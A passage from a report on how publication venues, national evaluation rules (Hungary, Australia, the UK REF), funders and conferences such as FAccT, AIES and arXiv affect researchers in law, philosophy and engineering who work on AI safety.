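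Posting a preprint helps only somewhat. In Gabashvili's data, the models tested in preprints were about 109 days newer than those in manuscripts submitted to journals, after adjustment for the year and how she found the paper. The difference disappeared in a statistical model with more controls. In three preprints from Iacono's collection, all posted on July 15, 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

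### Paying for public reviews

Readers of working papers have to judge quality for themselves, often by the author's name or university. The Unjournal, a nonprofit, tries to help by paying experts to evaluate economics and other social science papers in public. It does not accept or reject papers, and it publishes only the evaluations and ratings, so an author can still send the paper to a journal (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang 2025, in *Public Research Evaluation*). The Alignment Journal, a new journal for AI alignment research, also pays reviewers.

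Authors can submit work, but The Unjournal also commissions evaluations of papers it considers important, including papers by prominent academics. It wants to do this soon after a working paper appears, according to its *Open, reliable, and useful evaluation*, and offers evaluators extra money for being prompt and careful. Its selection criteria include how relevant the research is to decisions, how prominent it is and whether an evaluation would come at a useful time. Its *Unjournal AI-assisted research prioritization dashboard (very early prototype)* describes an experiment in which AI models search for recent papers and score them on these criteria. The Unjournal admits that many of the suggestions are mediocre.

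The Unjournal usually has two experts evaluate each paper. They write something like a referee report, assess the paper's main claim, and score the work from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, giving a range to show how sure they are. They also rate the paper twice from 0 to 5 on a scale of journal tiers, once for the tier it deserves and once for the tier where they expect it to be published. A committee member can understand these tier ratings without having heard of The Unjournal.

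The Unjournal's listing on EconPapers, a database of economics research, shows evaluations of 18 papers, dated 2025 and early 2026. Most of the papers are about subjects such as poverty, health and animal welfare. The only one about AI safety is a survey of experts on how companies developing artificial general intelligence should manage risk. The survey appeared in May 2023, and its evaluation, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025), is dated May 27, 2025, a two-year wait that is no shorter than a journal's.

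Earlier work on AI includes a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Seth Benzell gives the chapter 80 out of 100 and a journal tier of 4, while Philip Trammell gives it 92 and a 5. The Unjournal has also evaluated a report on a forecasting tournament about existential risks, a version of which later appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, and a paper on existential risk and economic growth. Trammell co-wrote that last paper, and Benzell was one of its evaluators (*Evaluation 1 of "Existential Risk and Growth"*, 2024). The field is small, but public reviewing lets readers see who reviewed whom, unless an evaluator chooses to stay anonymous.

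A tenure committee could accept a high tier rating in place of a journal's name, but evidence that any committee does so is lacking. The Unjournal reports other kinds of success, such as contributing to the methods and funding decisions of GiveWell, which recommends charities. A public evaluation may give a junior economist useful criticism and something to mention in an application. Unlike an ordinary referee report, it also carries the risk that a bad score will stay online under her paper's title.

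### More submissions for the same referees

AI is now adding to the queue of papers at journals. A management scholar who studies how AI companies handle safety might well submit to *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, all editors of the journal, examined 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 onwards. They used a detection program, Pangram, to estimate how much of each abstract and review AI had written. Submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 were 42% higher than in the corresponding period two years earlier, and AI-assisted writing accounted for nearly all of the increase.

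| Estimated AI writing in the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did not visibly hurt authors, but heavy use was associated with much worse results. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the effect of AI on decisions was no longer significant, so the worse results may come from people with weaker papers using AI more, rather than from the writing itself.

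Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether career rules contribute to the surge in submissions. Many business schools count articles in a fixed list of 24 journals, which includes *Organization Science*. They compared 48 schools that had published markedly more in these journals after the list came out in 2005 with 48 matched schools that had not. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the first group rose more, and the extra papers were all in the categories with more than 15% AI writing. They admit that their measure of each school's incentives is crude, but the result suggests that a rule rewarding journal articles can lengthen the queue for everyone who has to publish in the same journals.

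How much longer authors wait when submissions rise depends on how much spare capacity a journal has. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is inversely proportional to spare capacity. If a journal's editors and referees are busy 60% of the time, a 42% rise in submissions would make them busy 85% of the time. Spare capacity would fall from 40% to 15%, making the average wait about 2.7 times as long. A journal that started at 70% would have almost no spare capacity left, and its waits would grow enormously. *Fighting Fire with Fire* also argues, without measuring actual delays, that a journal near full capacity has to accept longer waits or lower its standards.

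*Organization Science* avoided that choice by recruiting more volunteer editors. It increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, which kept the number of papers per editor steady or reduced it. Gartenberg and colleagues give no figures for waiting times, but these appointments probably prevented much of the delay that the queueing model predicts. Even so, some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, and over 30% of recent reviews show some AI writing. Reviews with more AI writing focus more on theory and less on data. A smaller journal that can't double its board would have to make authors wait or reject more papers unread.

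## National scoring and grant rules: Hungary, Australia and the United Kingdom

A philosopher who wants credit for an unusual publication can argue her case to the colleagues who read her file. She has no such chance if a national database has no category for the publication, or if a funding council rejects her application before any reviewer reads it. Lim and colleagues found that national rules also rely more on journal indexing than universities' own policies do.

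In Hungary, journal articles earn credit that most conference papers don't. Australia's main research funder once disqualified applicants for citing preprints. The British system allows almost any kind of research output, but universities choose what to submit, and in many subjects they submit mostly journal articles.

### Hungary: conference papers that don't count

*Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hungary still evaluates computer scientists mainly by their journal articles. In the United States, computer scientists can build a career on conference papers and show a sceptical dean guidance from their professional association, but that guidance carries no weight with a Hungarian doctoral school. Much technical AI safety work appears at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so an engineer working on AI safety in Hungary can face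 the same pressure to publish in journals as a philosopher in the United States.

Hungarian evaluators rely on a journal ranking from the company SCImago. D1 journals are the top 10%, Q1 journals the next 15%, and Q2 journals the 25% after that. The usual ranking for computer science conferences is CORE, which an Australasian association maintains. About 6% of conference papers appear at conferences with its highest grade, A\*, and another 11% at those graded A. Hungary's national publication database, MTMT, doesn't yet mark papers from these conferences, although its managers plan to.

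Tapolcai and colleagues know of only three doctoral schools whose regulations explicitly recognise high-quality conference papers. Later in their careers, researchers can apply for the title of Doctor of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, but the academy's mathematics section, which covers theoretical computer science, considers top conference papers only through a category of highlighted citations. Grant juries have been more flexible, giving conference papers a significant role in two of the main competitive schemes.

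The rules began to change in 2026. A\* and A conference papers are now among the indicators in the funding contract of HUN-REN, a national network of research institutes, and in the performance targets of some universities. A fourth doctoral school is introducing a similar system.

The old rules still force someone starting a doctorate in Hungary to choose between journal articles, which help her get the degree and later Hungarian grants, and A\* papers, which help her get a job abroad. At the Technion in Israel, by contrast, a doctoral candidate needs a first-author A\* paper before she can defend her thesis.

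Tapolcai and colleagues looked at where 442 researchers with a record at these conferences now work. They counted an A\* paper as one point, an A paper as a third, and papers from lower-ranked conferences as less. An A paper counts for a third because conferences graded A or better publish about three times as many papers as A\* conferences alone. This weighting is based on the assumption that papers in a rarer category are worth more.

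| Points | Researchers | In research in Hungary | In Hungarian industry | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 56 | 12 | 1 | 43 (77%) |
| 6 to 12 | 58 | 23 | 4 | 31 (53%) |
| 3 to 6 | 100 | 55 | 12 | 33 (33%) |
| 1 to 3 | 228 | 136 | 43 | 49 (21%) |

Researchers who are more successful at conferences are more likely to have left Hungary. Publication rules are only one possible reason. Foreign universities and companies also pay more and have larger research groups, and some researchers may have earned most of their points after they moved. The same researchers' total output of A\* papers, including those they wrote abroad, has risen sharply, while the number with a Hungarian affiliation has grown only moderately. Hungary's incentives could explain this difference, but so could a shortage of money.

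### Writing the same paper twice

Some researchers who stay rewrite an accepted conference paper as a journal article only to get credit at home. Tapolcai and colleagues call this "double bookkeeping". To see how common it is, they matched conference papers to journal articles with the same title in the MTMT database. They report that 77% of the conference papers had no journal version, although the totals in their table come to 75% (2,576 of 3,455). Another 328 papers were not in the database.

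Only 551 papers, or 16%, had a matching journal article. The true share is probably higher, because authors often change the title when they expand a paper. Even so, most papers are probably never expanded into journal articles, and a system based on journal articles probably leaves out most of what computer scientists publish. Title matching can't measure how many months researchers spend on the journal versions.

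The journal versions also tend to appear in less selective venues than the originals. Tapolcai and colleagues place an A conference between a D1 and a Q1 journal in selectivity, but 120 of the 197 journal versions of A papers appeared in Q2 journals. An evaluator who counts only the journal version would give the author less credit than the original deserved. Journal versions of A\* papers did better, with 22 of 45 appearing in D1 journals.

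Tapolcai and colleagues recommend that evaluators automatically treat a paper at an A\* conference as equal to a D1 article and a paper at an A conference as equal to a Q1 article. They want less pressure to publish in journals at every career stage, including habilitation, a qualification after the doctorate that leads towards a professorship. They also recommend funding young researchers' conference fees and travel. They advise against creating a Hungarian conference ranking, because CORE is good enough and a small country can't afford to maintain its own.

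Experience in China suggests that such a rule would change where people publish. Several Chinese universities pay for papers at A\* and A conferences, using their own lists, which differ little from CORE. Since the payments began, Chinese researchers have become more visible at those conferences but not at B and C conferences. The enormous growth of Chinese computer science over the same years probably doesn't explain this difference, because growth alone would have raised numbers at the lower-ranked conferences too.

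The study's six authors are all from institutions that would gain from the change, and they concede that conferences can't replace the long, detailed review a journal offers. For AI safety, the larger limitation is that the proposal covers little of the field's writing. The study counts only main-track conference papers and leaves out workshops, where much early safety research appears. Preprints and forum posts would still not count. A Hungarian lawyer who co-writes a paper for ICML with engineers would benefit only if her law faculty decided to use a ranking of computer science conferences.

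### Australia: disqualified for citing a preprint

The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds most academic fields outside medicine, barred applicants from citing preprints in applications for its 2021 funding calls, Chemistry World reported. An applicant could lose the chance of a grant by citing someone else's preprint, a harsher penalty than in Hungary, where computer scientists got no credit for certain papers of their own.

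Few people noticed the rule until August 2021, when the council declared at least 20 fellowship applications ineligible. Research Professional News' *Universities urge ARC to review preprints ban* reports that they were for the Discovery Early Career Researcher Awards and the Future Fellowships. Both schemes limit how often a researcher may apply, so some of the applicants would never have had another chance. The number of ineligible applications eventually reached 32, all from physicists who had followed their field's normal practice of posting and citing preprints.

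The medical research council, a separate funder, announced on August 23 that it would accept preprints from October. On September 14, the ARC said it would no longer automatically disqualify applicants who cited preprints. Reviewers would consider preprints as part of "a holistic assessment of research outputs", according to the statement quoted in Research Professional News' *Australian Research Council ends preprint ban*.

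At first the reversal applied only to future rounds. Times Higher Education's *Australian Research Council abandons preprints ban* (2021) reported that it would not help the 32 physicists, and that thousands of people whose applications were under consideration could still be ruled out for citing a preprint. Two weeks later, it was unclear whether applicants could win an appeal by arguing that the rule was bad. Times Higher Education's *Flawed preprints ban ‘not grounds for appeal’* (2021) suggested that the outcome would depend on whether officials had applied the rule correctly. Times Higher Education's *Australian researchers win appeals over preprints ban* (2021) reported in December that the appeals committee had upheld the 28 appeals it received and extended its ruling to the other applicants, so all 32 won. Their applications became eligible again, months late, but no one was guaranteed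 a grant.

The policy that replaced the ban lets applicants cite preprints but leaves peer reviewers to decide how much weight to give them. A reviewer from a discipline that distrusts unreviewed work can still mark an applicant down for listing mostly preprints rather than journal articles.

Had the ban lasted, it would have affected AI safety researchers too. In spring 2024, for instance, a philosopher who wanted to build on Thornley's shutdown theorems could have cited only his draft, because the article did not come out until June. She would have had to either cite the draft and risk disqualification, or leave out the most relevant work on her subject and look ignorant to any reviewer who knew it. A ban on citing preprints especially harms grant proposals, because applicants have to show that nobody has already done what they plan to do.

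### The United Kingdom: almost everything is eligible

British universities receive much of their research money as block grants, and the size of each grant depends on the Research Excellence Framework (REF). In this periodic exercise, panels of academics grade the work each university submits in each subject. The next one, REF 2029, covers work that first became public between January 2021 and December 2028.

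Research outputs make up 55% of a submission's overall grade in REF 2029, according to its guidance on outputs (2025). A philosophy department with ten full-time researchers would submit 25 outputs for the eight-year period, an average of 2.5 per researcher. This is far fewer than a philosopher needs for tenure at Saint Louis University in the United States, so the REF puts more pressure on the quality of publications than on their number.

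The guidance defines research broadly, as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". Eligible work includes software, datasets and policy analyses as well as articles and books, and panels must assess all forms of output on an equal basis. Universities may also submit confidential reports with the sponsor's permission, which could help a researcher who advises a government on AI risks it doesn't want to publicise.

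Some of these categories suit AI safety research. Under the definitions Solent University reproduces, a working paper can be a preprint or a piece self-published to encourage discussion, which seems to cover a careful post on the Alignment Forum. *Annex K*, the REF's glossary for the previous exercise, also includes short articles that critically examine a published paper's results. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* holds such notes to a higher standard than full articles, but REF panels have no rule against them.

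According to the University of Birmingham's *REF and open access*, journal articles normally have to be free to read, as do conference papers in series with a serial number. This requirement does not apply to books, datasets or code.

The REF also removes the reason researchers in Hungary have for publishing a conference paper again in a journal. If a university submits two outputs that share a lot of material, the panel credits that material only once, so a journal version that adds little to the conference paper earns no extra credit. However, a university can submit an interdisciplinary paper to two panels, which grade it separately. For example, it could submit an article on the moral reasoning of language models under both philosophy and computer science.

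These rules were close to final in 2026. According to REF 2029's *REF survey information* (2026), a survey on a few remaining proposals ran until September 4, and the final guidance was due in the autumn.

### What the rules mean for people who change jobs

In REF 2021, a university had to submit at least one output for every researcher. REF 2029 sets no minimum and expects no more than five outputs from any one person. A department can therefore employ someone who writes mainly for AI safety forums without having to submit their forum posts for assessment. Employing that person still adds 2.5 to the number of outputs the department needs, so colleagues have to supply those outputs.

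A university can submit an output only if it employed an author in a research role for at least twelve continuous months, at a minimum of a fifth of full-time hours. A seven-month fellowship like the one CAIS ran for philosophers would be too short. Work that doctoral students write alone is not eligible either.

Under the REF, a university can claim an article that comes out while the author works there, or up to two years after she did the research there, but not one that came out before it hired her. If a British department hires a philosopher who has already published three articles on AI safety, it can't count those articles. An article still awaiting publication when she moves can count, so a publication delay may help her when she applies for the job.

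Books and other long works are an exception, because a university can submit one that came out up to five years before its author joined. REF 2029 allows this so that universities don't stop supporting research that takes years, but the exception also makes a candidate with a recent book more valuable than one with the same amount of work in articles. The general rule is meant to make universities hire people for what they will write next, but hiring committees still have to predict that, and past journal articles are the obvious evidence.

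### What universities actually sent in

Universities could already submit working papers, software and website content to REF 2021, but they submitted very few. The table uses figures from REF 2021's *Overview Report by Main Panel B and Sub-panels 7 to 12* (2022), which covers computer science, and social science figures from REF 2021 (2022). The social science figures count a long book twice if the panel agreed to give it double weight.

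| Subject | Outputs | Journal articles | Books and chapters | Conference papers | Working papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7,296 | 5,573 (76%) | 37 | 1,672 (23%) | 3 |
| Economics | 2,232 | 2,128 (95%) | 17 | 1 | 86 (4%) |
| Business and management | 16,038 | 15,565 (97%) | 341 | 42 | 58 |
| Politics | 4,710 | 3,071 (65%) | 1,616 | 0 | 9 |
| Law | 5,867 | 3,401 (58%) | 2,381 | 4 | 31 |

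Even British computer scientists, whose field's leading venues are often conferences, submitted more than three journal articles for each conference paper. Part of the gap may exist because a conference paper that appears in a journal can count as an article. Economists rely on working papers for years before a journal accepts them, yet working papers made up only 4% of the outputs that economics departments submitted. Of the more than seven thousand outputs the computer science panel received, three were software, website content or data.

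The arts and humanities report from REF 2021 (2022) praises the variety of work that its panels received. Those panels cover philosophy, but also music, art and drama, where a performance can be a research output, so the praise is little evidence of variety in philosophers' work.

Universities chose which work to submit, so these totals can't show that panels would have graded other work lower. The equal-treatment rule bars panels from marking down a preprint for being a preprint, but universities can still leave preprints out, and they have reasons to do so.

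Universities have to guess grades in advance, and many run mock exercises in which staff put forward their best work and colleagues grade it. A paper in a leading journal has already satisfied an editor and probably two referees. A forum post has no such backing, and the colleague grading it may know nothing about AI. With only 2.5 places per person, a department that has enough journal articles never needs to risk submitting a forum post. Some universities try to widen the choice. Bournemouth University's *REF mock exercise 2026* (2026) lets researchers nominate up to five outputs each and encourages them to include conference papers and digital artefacts.

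Departments may also doubt that panels can ignore where a paper appeared. In 2021, the 25 members of the computer science panel assessed 7,303 outputs with three readers for each, or about 876 readings per member. Someone with that workload might well be tempted to glance at the venue. The panel also welcomed short statements on why an output was significant. Its examples of good content for these statements included best-paper prizes, which conference papers can win but forum posts rarely do.

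Nobody outside the panels can check directly whether they treat all outputs equally, because the REF doesn't publish grades for individual outputs. Johnson and Gibson's *Thirty Years of Legal Research* examines the question indirectly for law by comparing each university's average grade with the mix of work it submitted, using 30,028 outputs from six exercises between 1992 and 2021. Articles were always the most common type, but in every exercise except 1996, universities that submitted proportionally more of them tended to get lower grades. Those that submitted more books tended to get higher grades. In 2021 the correlation between a university's grade and its share of double-weighted books was 0.57.

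This suggests that a British law school would be unwise to insist on articles for the sake of the REF. It doesn't prove that panels prefer books, because the strongest law schools may both give their staff more time to write books and produce better articles. A legal scholar with a book-length argument about liability for AI agents has less reason to split it into articles than a philosopher on the American tenure track.

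Johnson and Gibson found that law schools that labelled more of their submissions as interdisciplinary tended to get lower grades in 2021, with a correlation of −0.56. In 2014 the correlation was 0.43. Universities used the label inconsistently, and more than half of the law schools didn't use it at all in 2021, so the 2021 correlation may reflect which schools chose to use it. REF 2029 has dropped the label.

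British law schools' submissions also show a preference for certain journals. The schools submitted articles from 1,998 journals between 2001 and 2021, but in each exercise no more than 7.5% of the titles accounted for half the articles. The *Modern Law Review* alone averaged 130 submissions per exercise. American law reviews, which have published some of the best-known legal work on AI safety, hardly appear. The ten highest-ranked supplied six submissions in total across the three most recent exercises.

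### Whether reform agreements change the criteria

The 2013 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) and the 2022 agreement that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) both ask institutions to rely less on journals. Signatories of the 2022 agreement promise to base their assessments mainly on qualitative judgement and to recognise a wider range of work. An institution can sign either agreement without changing its promotion form, so signatures are poor evidence of reform. Written criteria are better evidence, and what researchers submit under them is better still.

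On the first measure, Hungary changed its criteria in 2026. But the new indicators reward a paper for appearing at a highly ranked conference, which is the kind of shortcut DORA opposes. Tapolcai and colleagues want to extend that approach, and mention neither agreement. A better list of venues may help an engineer working on AI safety more than a promise to read her work, because an official can apply the list the next day. But a philosopher whose best paper is on a preprint server would benefit only if evaluators kept that promise.

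Australia changed its rule within weeks, after a public outcry over named people who had lost their chance of a fellowship. The ban was also easier to remove than an unwritten preference for journals would be, because it was one explicit condition that critics could target.

The United Kingdom's written rule for 2029 makes nearly all the changes a reformer could ask for. *Cultivating conformity or promoting pluralism?* (2026), a working paper from the British International Studies Association, interprets the new wording as a deliberate move away from treating outputs as "discrete countable products". Universities will also have to explain how well their submissions represent the types of output their researchers produce, although panels won't score the explanation directly.

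Past submissions give reason to doubt that the latest reforms will change what universities submit. Based on Johnson and Gibson's averages, articles made up 54% of the books, edited books, chapters and articles that law academics submitted in 2001, 61% in 2008, 64% in 2014 and 65% in 2021. Most of the increase came before DORA existed, and some of it may reflect changes in how universities classified online publications. Still, the share did not fall in the eight years after the declaration. Law is only one subject, and books have declined there for other reasons, such as academics submitting fewer new editions of textbooks. The first good test of the reforms will be the list of outputs that universities submit to REF 2029.

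### What AI safety funders ask for

Some funders of AI safety work have very different requirements for applicants. The CAIS philosophy fellowship and the AI risk post at Alabama's law school were both open to people who had not yet published on the subject, because both programmes exist to bring people into it.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, judges applicants partly on what they deliver after winning a grant. For a fund it opened in March 2025, it asked for an expression of interest and replied within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spent about two weeks improving a full application with help from a staff member, and received a decision within another four weeks. The whole process could take eight to ten weeks, less than the average wait for a decision from *Philosophical Studies*. The institute pays monthly in arrears, and only if the researcher submits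 reports on agreed milestones.

The institute's larger programme, the Alignment Project, offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers in disciplines "from computer sciences to cognitive science", according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board*. It also offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and access to private investors. The credits and investor access suit people who run experiments or start companies better than people who write about ethics or law. The advisory board includes Lincoln and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter. Its members will probably consider an applicant's record, but they know the field's conferences and would hardly need a journal version of a NeurIPS paper to recognise its quality.

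A grant of this kind can also help with promotion. Most promotion policies mention research funding, so even a committee unfamiliar with the Alignment Forum will notice a £1 million grant. In Britain, a milestone report that contains original research might also qualify for the REF as a research report. But a philosopher who has spent two years writing reports for a funder, and has no articles under review when the grant ends, will have little to send to a hiring committee despite having met every milestone.

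## Conference papers that leave room for a journal article

A computing conference is one of the quickest ways for a lawyer or philosopher to get comments from people who build AI systems, but publishing there can leave her without the journal article she needs for tenure. Suppose a law professor writes a paper arguing that companies should be liable for whatever their AI agents do unless they keep a record of each agent's actions. Engineers could tell her whether such records are practical, so she sends the paper to a computer science conference, which accepts it and publishes the full text in its proceedings. When she then submits it to law reviews, the editors turn it down because it is already in print, and her law school gives her little credit for the conference paper. A philosopher would have the same problem with any journal that refuses work already published in conference proceedings.

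A researcher whose field expects journal publications could follow a conference paper with a journal article on the same idea, but she would need enough new material to persuade an editor that it was a different paper. An engineer in her position would not need the second article, because the conference paper would already count.

Some conferences offer non-archival presentation. Reviewers assess the paper and the author presents it, but the proceedings don't include the full text, so a journal can still publish it.

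### The choice at FAccT

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is an annual meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists. Its topics include audits of AI models, legal liability and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety". According to its 2026 call for papers, FAccT offers a non-archival option so that authors can still submit their work to journals in their own discipline or to law reviews.

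Authors choose between the two kinds of submission when they register a title and abstract, and can't switch later, according to the author guide from ACM FAccT (2026). For the 2026 conference, the registration deadline was January 8, five days before full papers were due. Both kinds can have up to 14 single-column pages, excluding references, and have to meet the same standard. Three reviewers and the area chair who oversees them typically assess each paper. The organisers don't tell reviewers which kind they are reading, in case it influences them. A reviewer who knew that a paper was going to a law review might treat it as a work in progress.

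Archival papers must use the ACM's reference format, while non-archival papers can use any style. The guide's example is Bluebook, the standard legal citation system in the United States, so a lawyer can keep the footnotes she will need for a law review.

If ACM FAccT accepts a non-archival paper, only the paper's title, authors and abstract appear in the proceedings and on the conference website. In its 2026 instructions, FAccT also let authors add a link to the full paper.

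The non-archival option also relaxes the rule of exclusive submission. FAccT will review a non-archival paper that is under review at a journal, as long as no journal has accepted it by the conference's submission deadline. If the journal also allows this, submitting to the conference doesn't delay the journal article. A philosopher who sent a paper to FAccT and to a journal in January 2026 could have presented it in June. If the journal took 20.5 months, the average calculated earlier for a philosophy paper, it would accept the paper around the end of September 2027.

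Timing matters more for lawyers. Most American law reviews open for submissions in February, after FAccT's deadline, so an author can submit an article to both in the same season. But an article that a law review accepted the previous autumn is no longer eligible for FAccT.

### One page and a link at AIES

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) has a similar arrangement. Its 2026 call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, lets authors publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings with a link to the full paper. They must keep the link working for at least two years. AIES offers this option because some journals won't consider results that have already appeared in proceedings, even in preliminary form.

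| | FAccT 2026 | AIES 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the proceedings | Title, authors and abstract | One-page abstract with a link |
| Link to the full paper | Optional | Required for at least two years |
| Length limit, without references | 14 single-column pages | 10 two-column pages |
| Paper already under review at a journal | Allowed if non-archival | Allowed if non-archival |
| Full paper due | January 13 | May 21 |
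| Final decision | April 15 | July 16 |
| Conference | June | October 12–14 |

The required link to the full text at AIES is better for readers, who can study and cite the whole argument. FAccT's optional link lets an author keep her full text private until a journal has reviewed it. Both conferences publish her name beside the abstract, so a referee for a journal with anonymous review might recognise the paper from the conference programme and know who wrote it.

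A paper's subject may determine which conference its author submits it to. FAccT excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", which could rule out much AI safety research about systems more capable than today's. It might not accept Gallow's paper on what an AI with randomly chosen desires would do, for instance. AIES lists among its topics the control and alignment of AI systems and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves), but it especially encourages papers grounded in real uses of AI.

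### Who gets in, and who chooses the option

FAccT received 985 full papers for 2026, 21.3% more than the year before, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). The organisers rejected 52 without review for breaking rules such as those on length and anonymity. After the first round of review, they accepted 109 papers and requested revisions to another 304. They then accepted 216 of the revised papers, for a total of 325, or 33% of submissions.

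FAccT fitted two rounds of review into 92 days, from the deadline on January 13 to the final decisions on April 15, by giving everyone the same short deadlines. Authors had three days to answer the first reviews and three and a half weeks to revise, and reviewers then had a little over a week to read the new version. *Philosophical Studies* takes more than 92 days, on average, to reach a first decision.

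Thirty of the accepted papers had law and policy as their main area, and another 30 had normative foundations and implications, where most philosophers would fit. The two areas made up 18% of the programme, compared with 35% for papers on evaluating AI and other computing systems. The organisers don't report how many papers were submitted in each area, so lawyers and philosophers can't tell whether their odds were better or worse than 33%.

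The organisers' figures don't separate archival papers from non-archival ones either. In the call for papers, they wrote only that most authors had historically chosen the archival option. ACM FAccT's list of accepted papers for 2024, however, puts the eight non-archival papers under their own heading. Most concern law, philosophy or social science, with subjects including the legal duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms and how online marketplaces for AI models should police uploads.

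Two authors on that list used both options in the same year. Kathleen Creel, who works in philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University, wrote a solo non-archival paper on what happens when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Her archival paper, written with three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won a best paper award. Emily Black of Barnard College had a non-archival paper with four co-authors, including the law professor Pauline Kim, and an archival one with two other people. The list doesn't include anyone's reasons, but this is what we would expect if authors decide paper by paper, according to who needs credit and where.

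EAAMO, a smaller ACM conference on equity and access in algorithms, also accepts non-archival papers. Its 2025 *Accepted Papers* list marks "The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation", by Benjamin Laufer and others, as non-archival.

### What the author pays for it

An author who takes this route has to satisfy two sets of reviewers. At FAccT she may go through two rounds of review, and the journal's referees then start from the beginning. They may want her to undo changes she made for the conference. If the paper is already at a journal, she will have to keep track of two versions.

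The revisions can also be wasted. FAccT rejected 88 (29%) of the 304 papers it had sent back to authors. Some authors had made the requested changes and were understandably annoyed. The organisers reply that making these changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that they can make a paper worse overall. They also admit that some reviews lacked detail because reviewers had too little time, which weakens the main reason for a lawyer or philosopher to submit.

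The page limit is harder on lawyers than on philosophers. Fourteen single-column pages hold perhaps 8,000 words. Many philosophy articles would fit with modest cuts, but a lawyer would have to cut more than half of a typical law review article for the conference and restore it for the journal. She could move the cut material into an appendix of any length, but reviewers don't have to read it.

The author gets little formal credit for this work until a journal accepts the paper. Her own department will probably see only a conference talk, and a computing department will see an abstract instead of the full paper it expects. At least one author also has to register and attend, normally in person, so someone has to pay for the trip.

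Publishing only an abstract presumably avoids any ACM publication fee. From 2026, the ACM charges for archival papers unless the author's institution has joined its open-access scheme or the author gets a waiver. About three-quarters of papers at ACM conferences currently need no fee, but a philosopher at a small college outside the scheme might have to pay for an archival paper.

The drawbacks are greatest when the authors come from different fields. A doctoral student in computer science who ran the experiments for a joint paper needs the archival version, since it may be her main publication that year. Her co-author in the law school needs the non-archival version so that he can still publish the work in a journal. Whoever gives way gets little career credit for months of work beyond a line on a CV. They have to decide before the registration deadline, possibly before they have finished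 the paper, and they can't add or remove an author afterwards.

They could instead write a technical paper for the proceedings and a legal one for a law review, if they have enough material for two distinct papers. Something like this division already exists in AI safety. "Visibility into AI Agents", an archival paper at FAccT 2024, is about how governments and others could keep track of what agents do. Its twelve authors include Noam Kolt, whose work on AI has also gone to law reviews, and Kevin Wei of Harvard Law School. Both also co-wrote another archival FAccT paper that year, on how much access outside auditors need to an AI model. Giving one joint paper to the proceedings is a small sacrifice for an established legal scholar, but a larger one for somebody who needs each article for tenure.

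The non-archival option therefore seems most useful to a philosopher who works alone, has a finished paper of ordinary length, and has already submitted it to a journal that allows non-archival conference versions. With a few weeks' extra work, she can reach an early audience.

### Why arXiv has become harder to use

Posting a preprint is quicker than presenting at either conference and requires no travel. Authors who want machine-learning researchers to find their work usually think first of arXiv, the free server where most of these researchers post their papers. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable but do not peer-review it. arXiv has introduced several restrictions since late 2025, and the one that most affects lawyers and philosophers applies to the type of paper they write.

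In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. According to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. 404 Media reported that arXiv described the change more as stricter enforcement of old rules than as a new policy. arXiv blamed generative AI for making papers fast and easy to write, especially those with no new research results. It warned that it would probably reject review articles and position papers submitted without proof of peer review.

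For a computer scientist, this means a delay of a few months until a conference decides, but for a philosopher who depends on journals, it could mean almost two years, by which time the paper would no longer be useful as a preprint. Whether the rule applies to her depends largely on how moderators classify her work. Thornley's theorems about shutdown look like new research, but an essay arguing that developers should never train AI systems to resist shutdown looks like a position paper. The rule covers only the computer science section, so it doesn't affect an economist who posts a model of AI risk in the economics section. However, the computer science section includes the category on computers and society, a natural place for work on AI governance.

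Other kinds of safety writing also fit arXiv badly. In its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv lists opinion pieces and proposals for future research separately from the types it typically accepts. The agenda on law and AI safety that Arbel and colleagues published on Lawfare is largely a list of open questions, and might well have counted as a proposal. But arXiv does typically accept comments on other papers, so a philosopher who has found a mistake in someone's argument may find it easier to post a comment there than to publish one in a journal.

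A non-archival paper at FAccT or AIES appears to satisfy arXiv's 2025 rule, which requires acceptance by a journal or conference after peer review. A philosopher could then post a position paper on arXiv about three months after submitting it to FAccT, while a journal was still considering it. A moderator might disagree that the paper qualifies, particularly because the proceedings would contain only an abstract.

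Since January 2026, a first-time arXiv author has needed an endorsement from someone who already posts there (Gault, 2026). Before that, an academic email address was enough. A law professor without a co-author in computer science may not know anyone who can endorse her.

### Two papers a month

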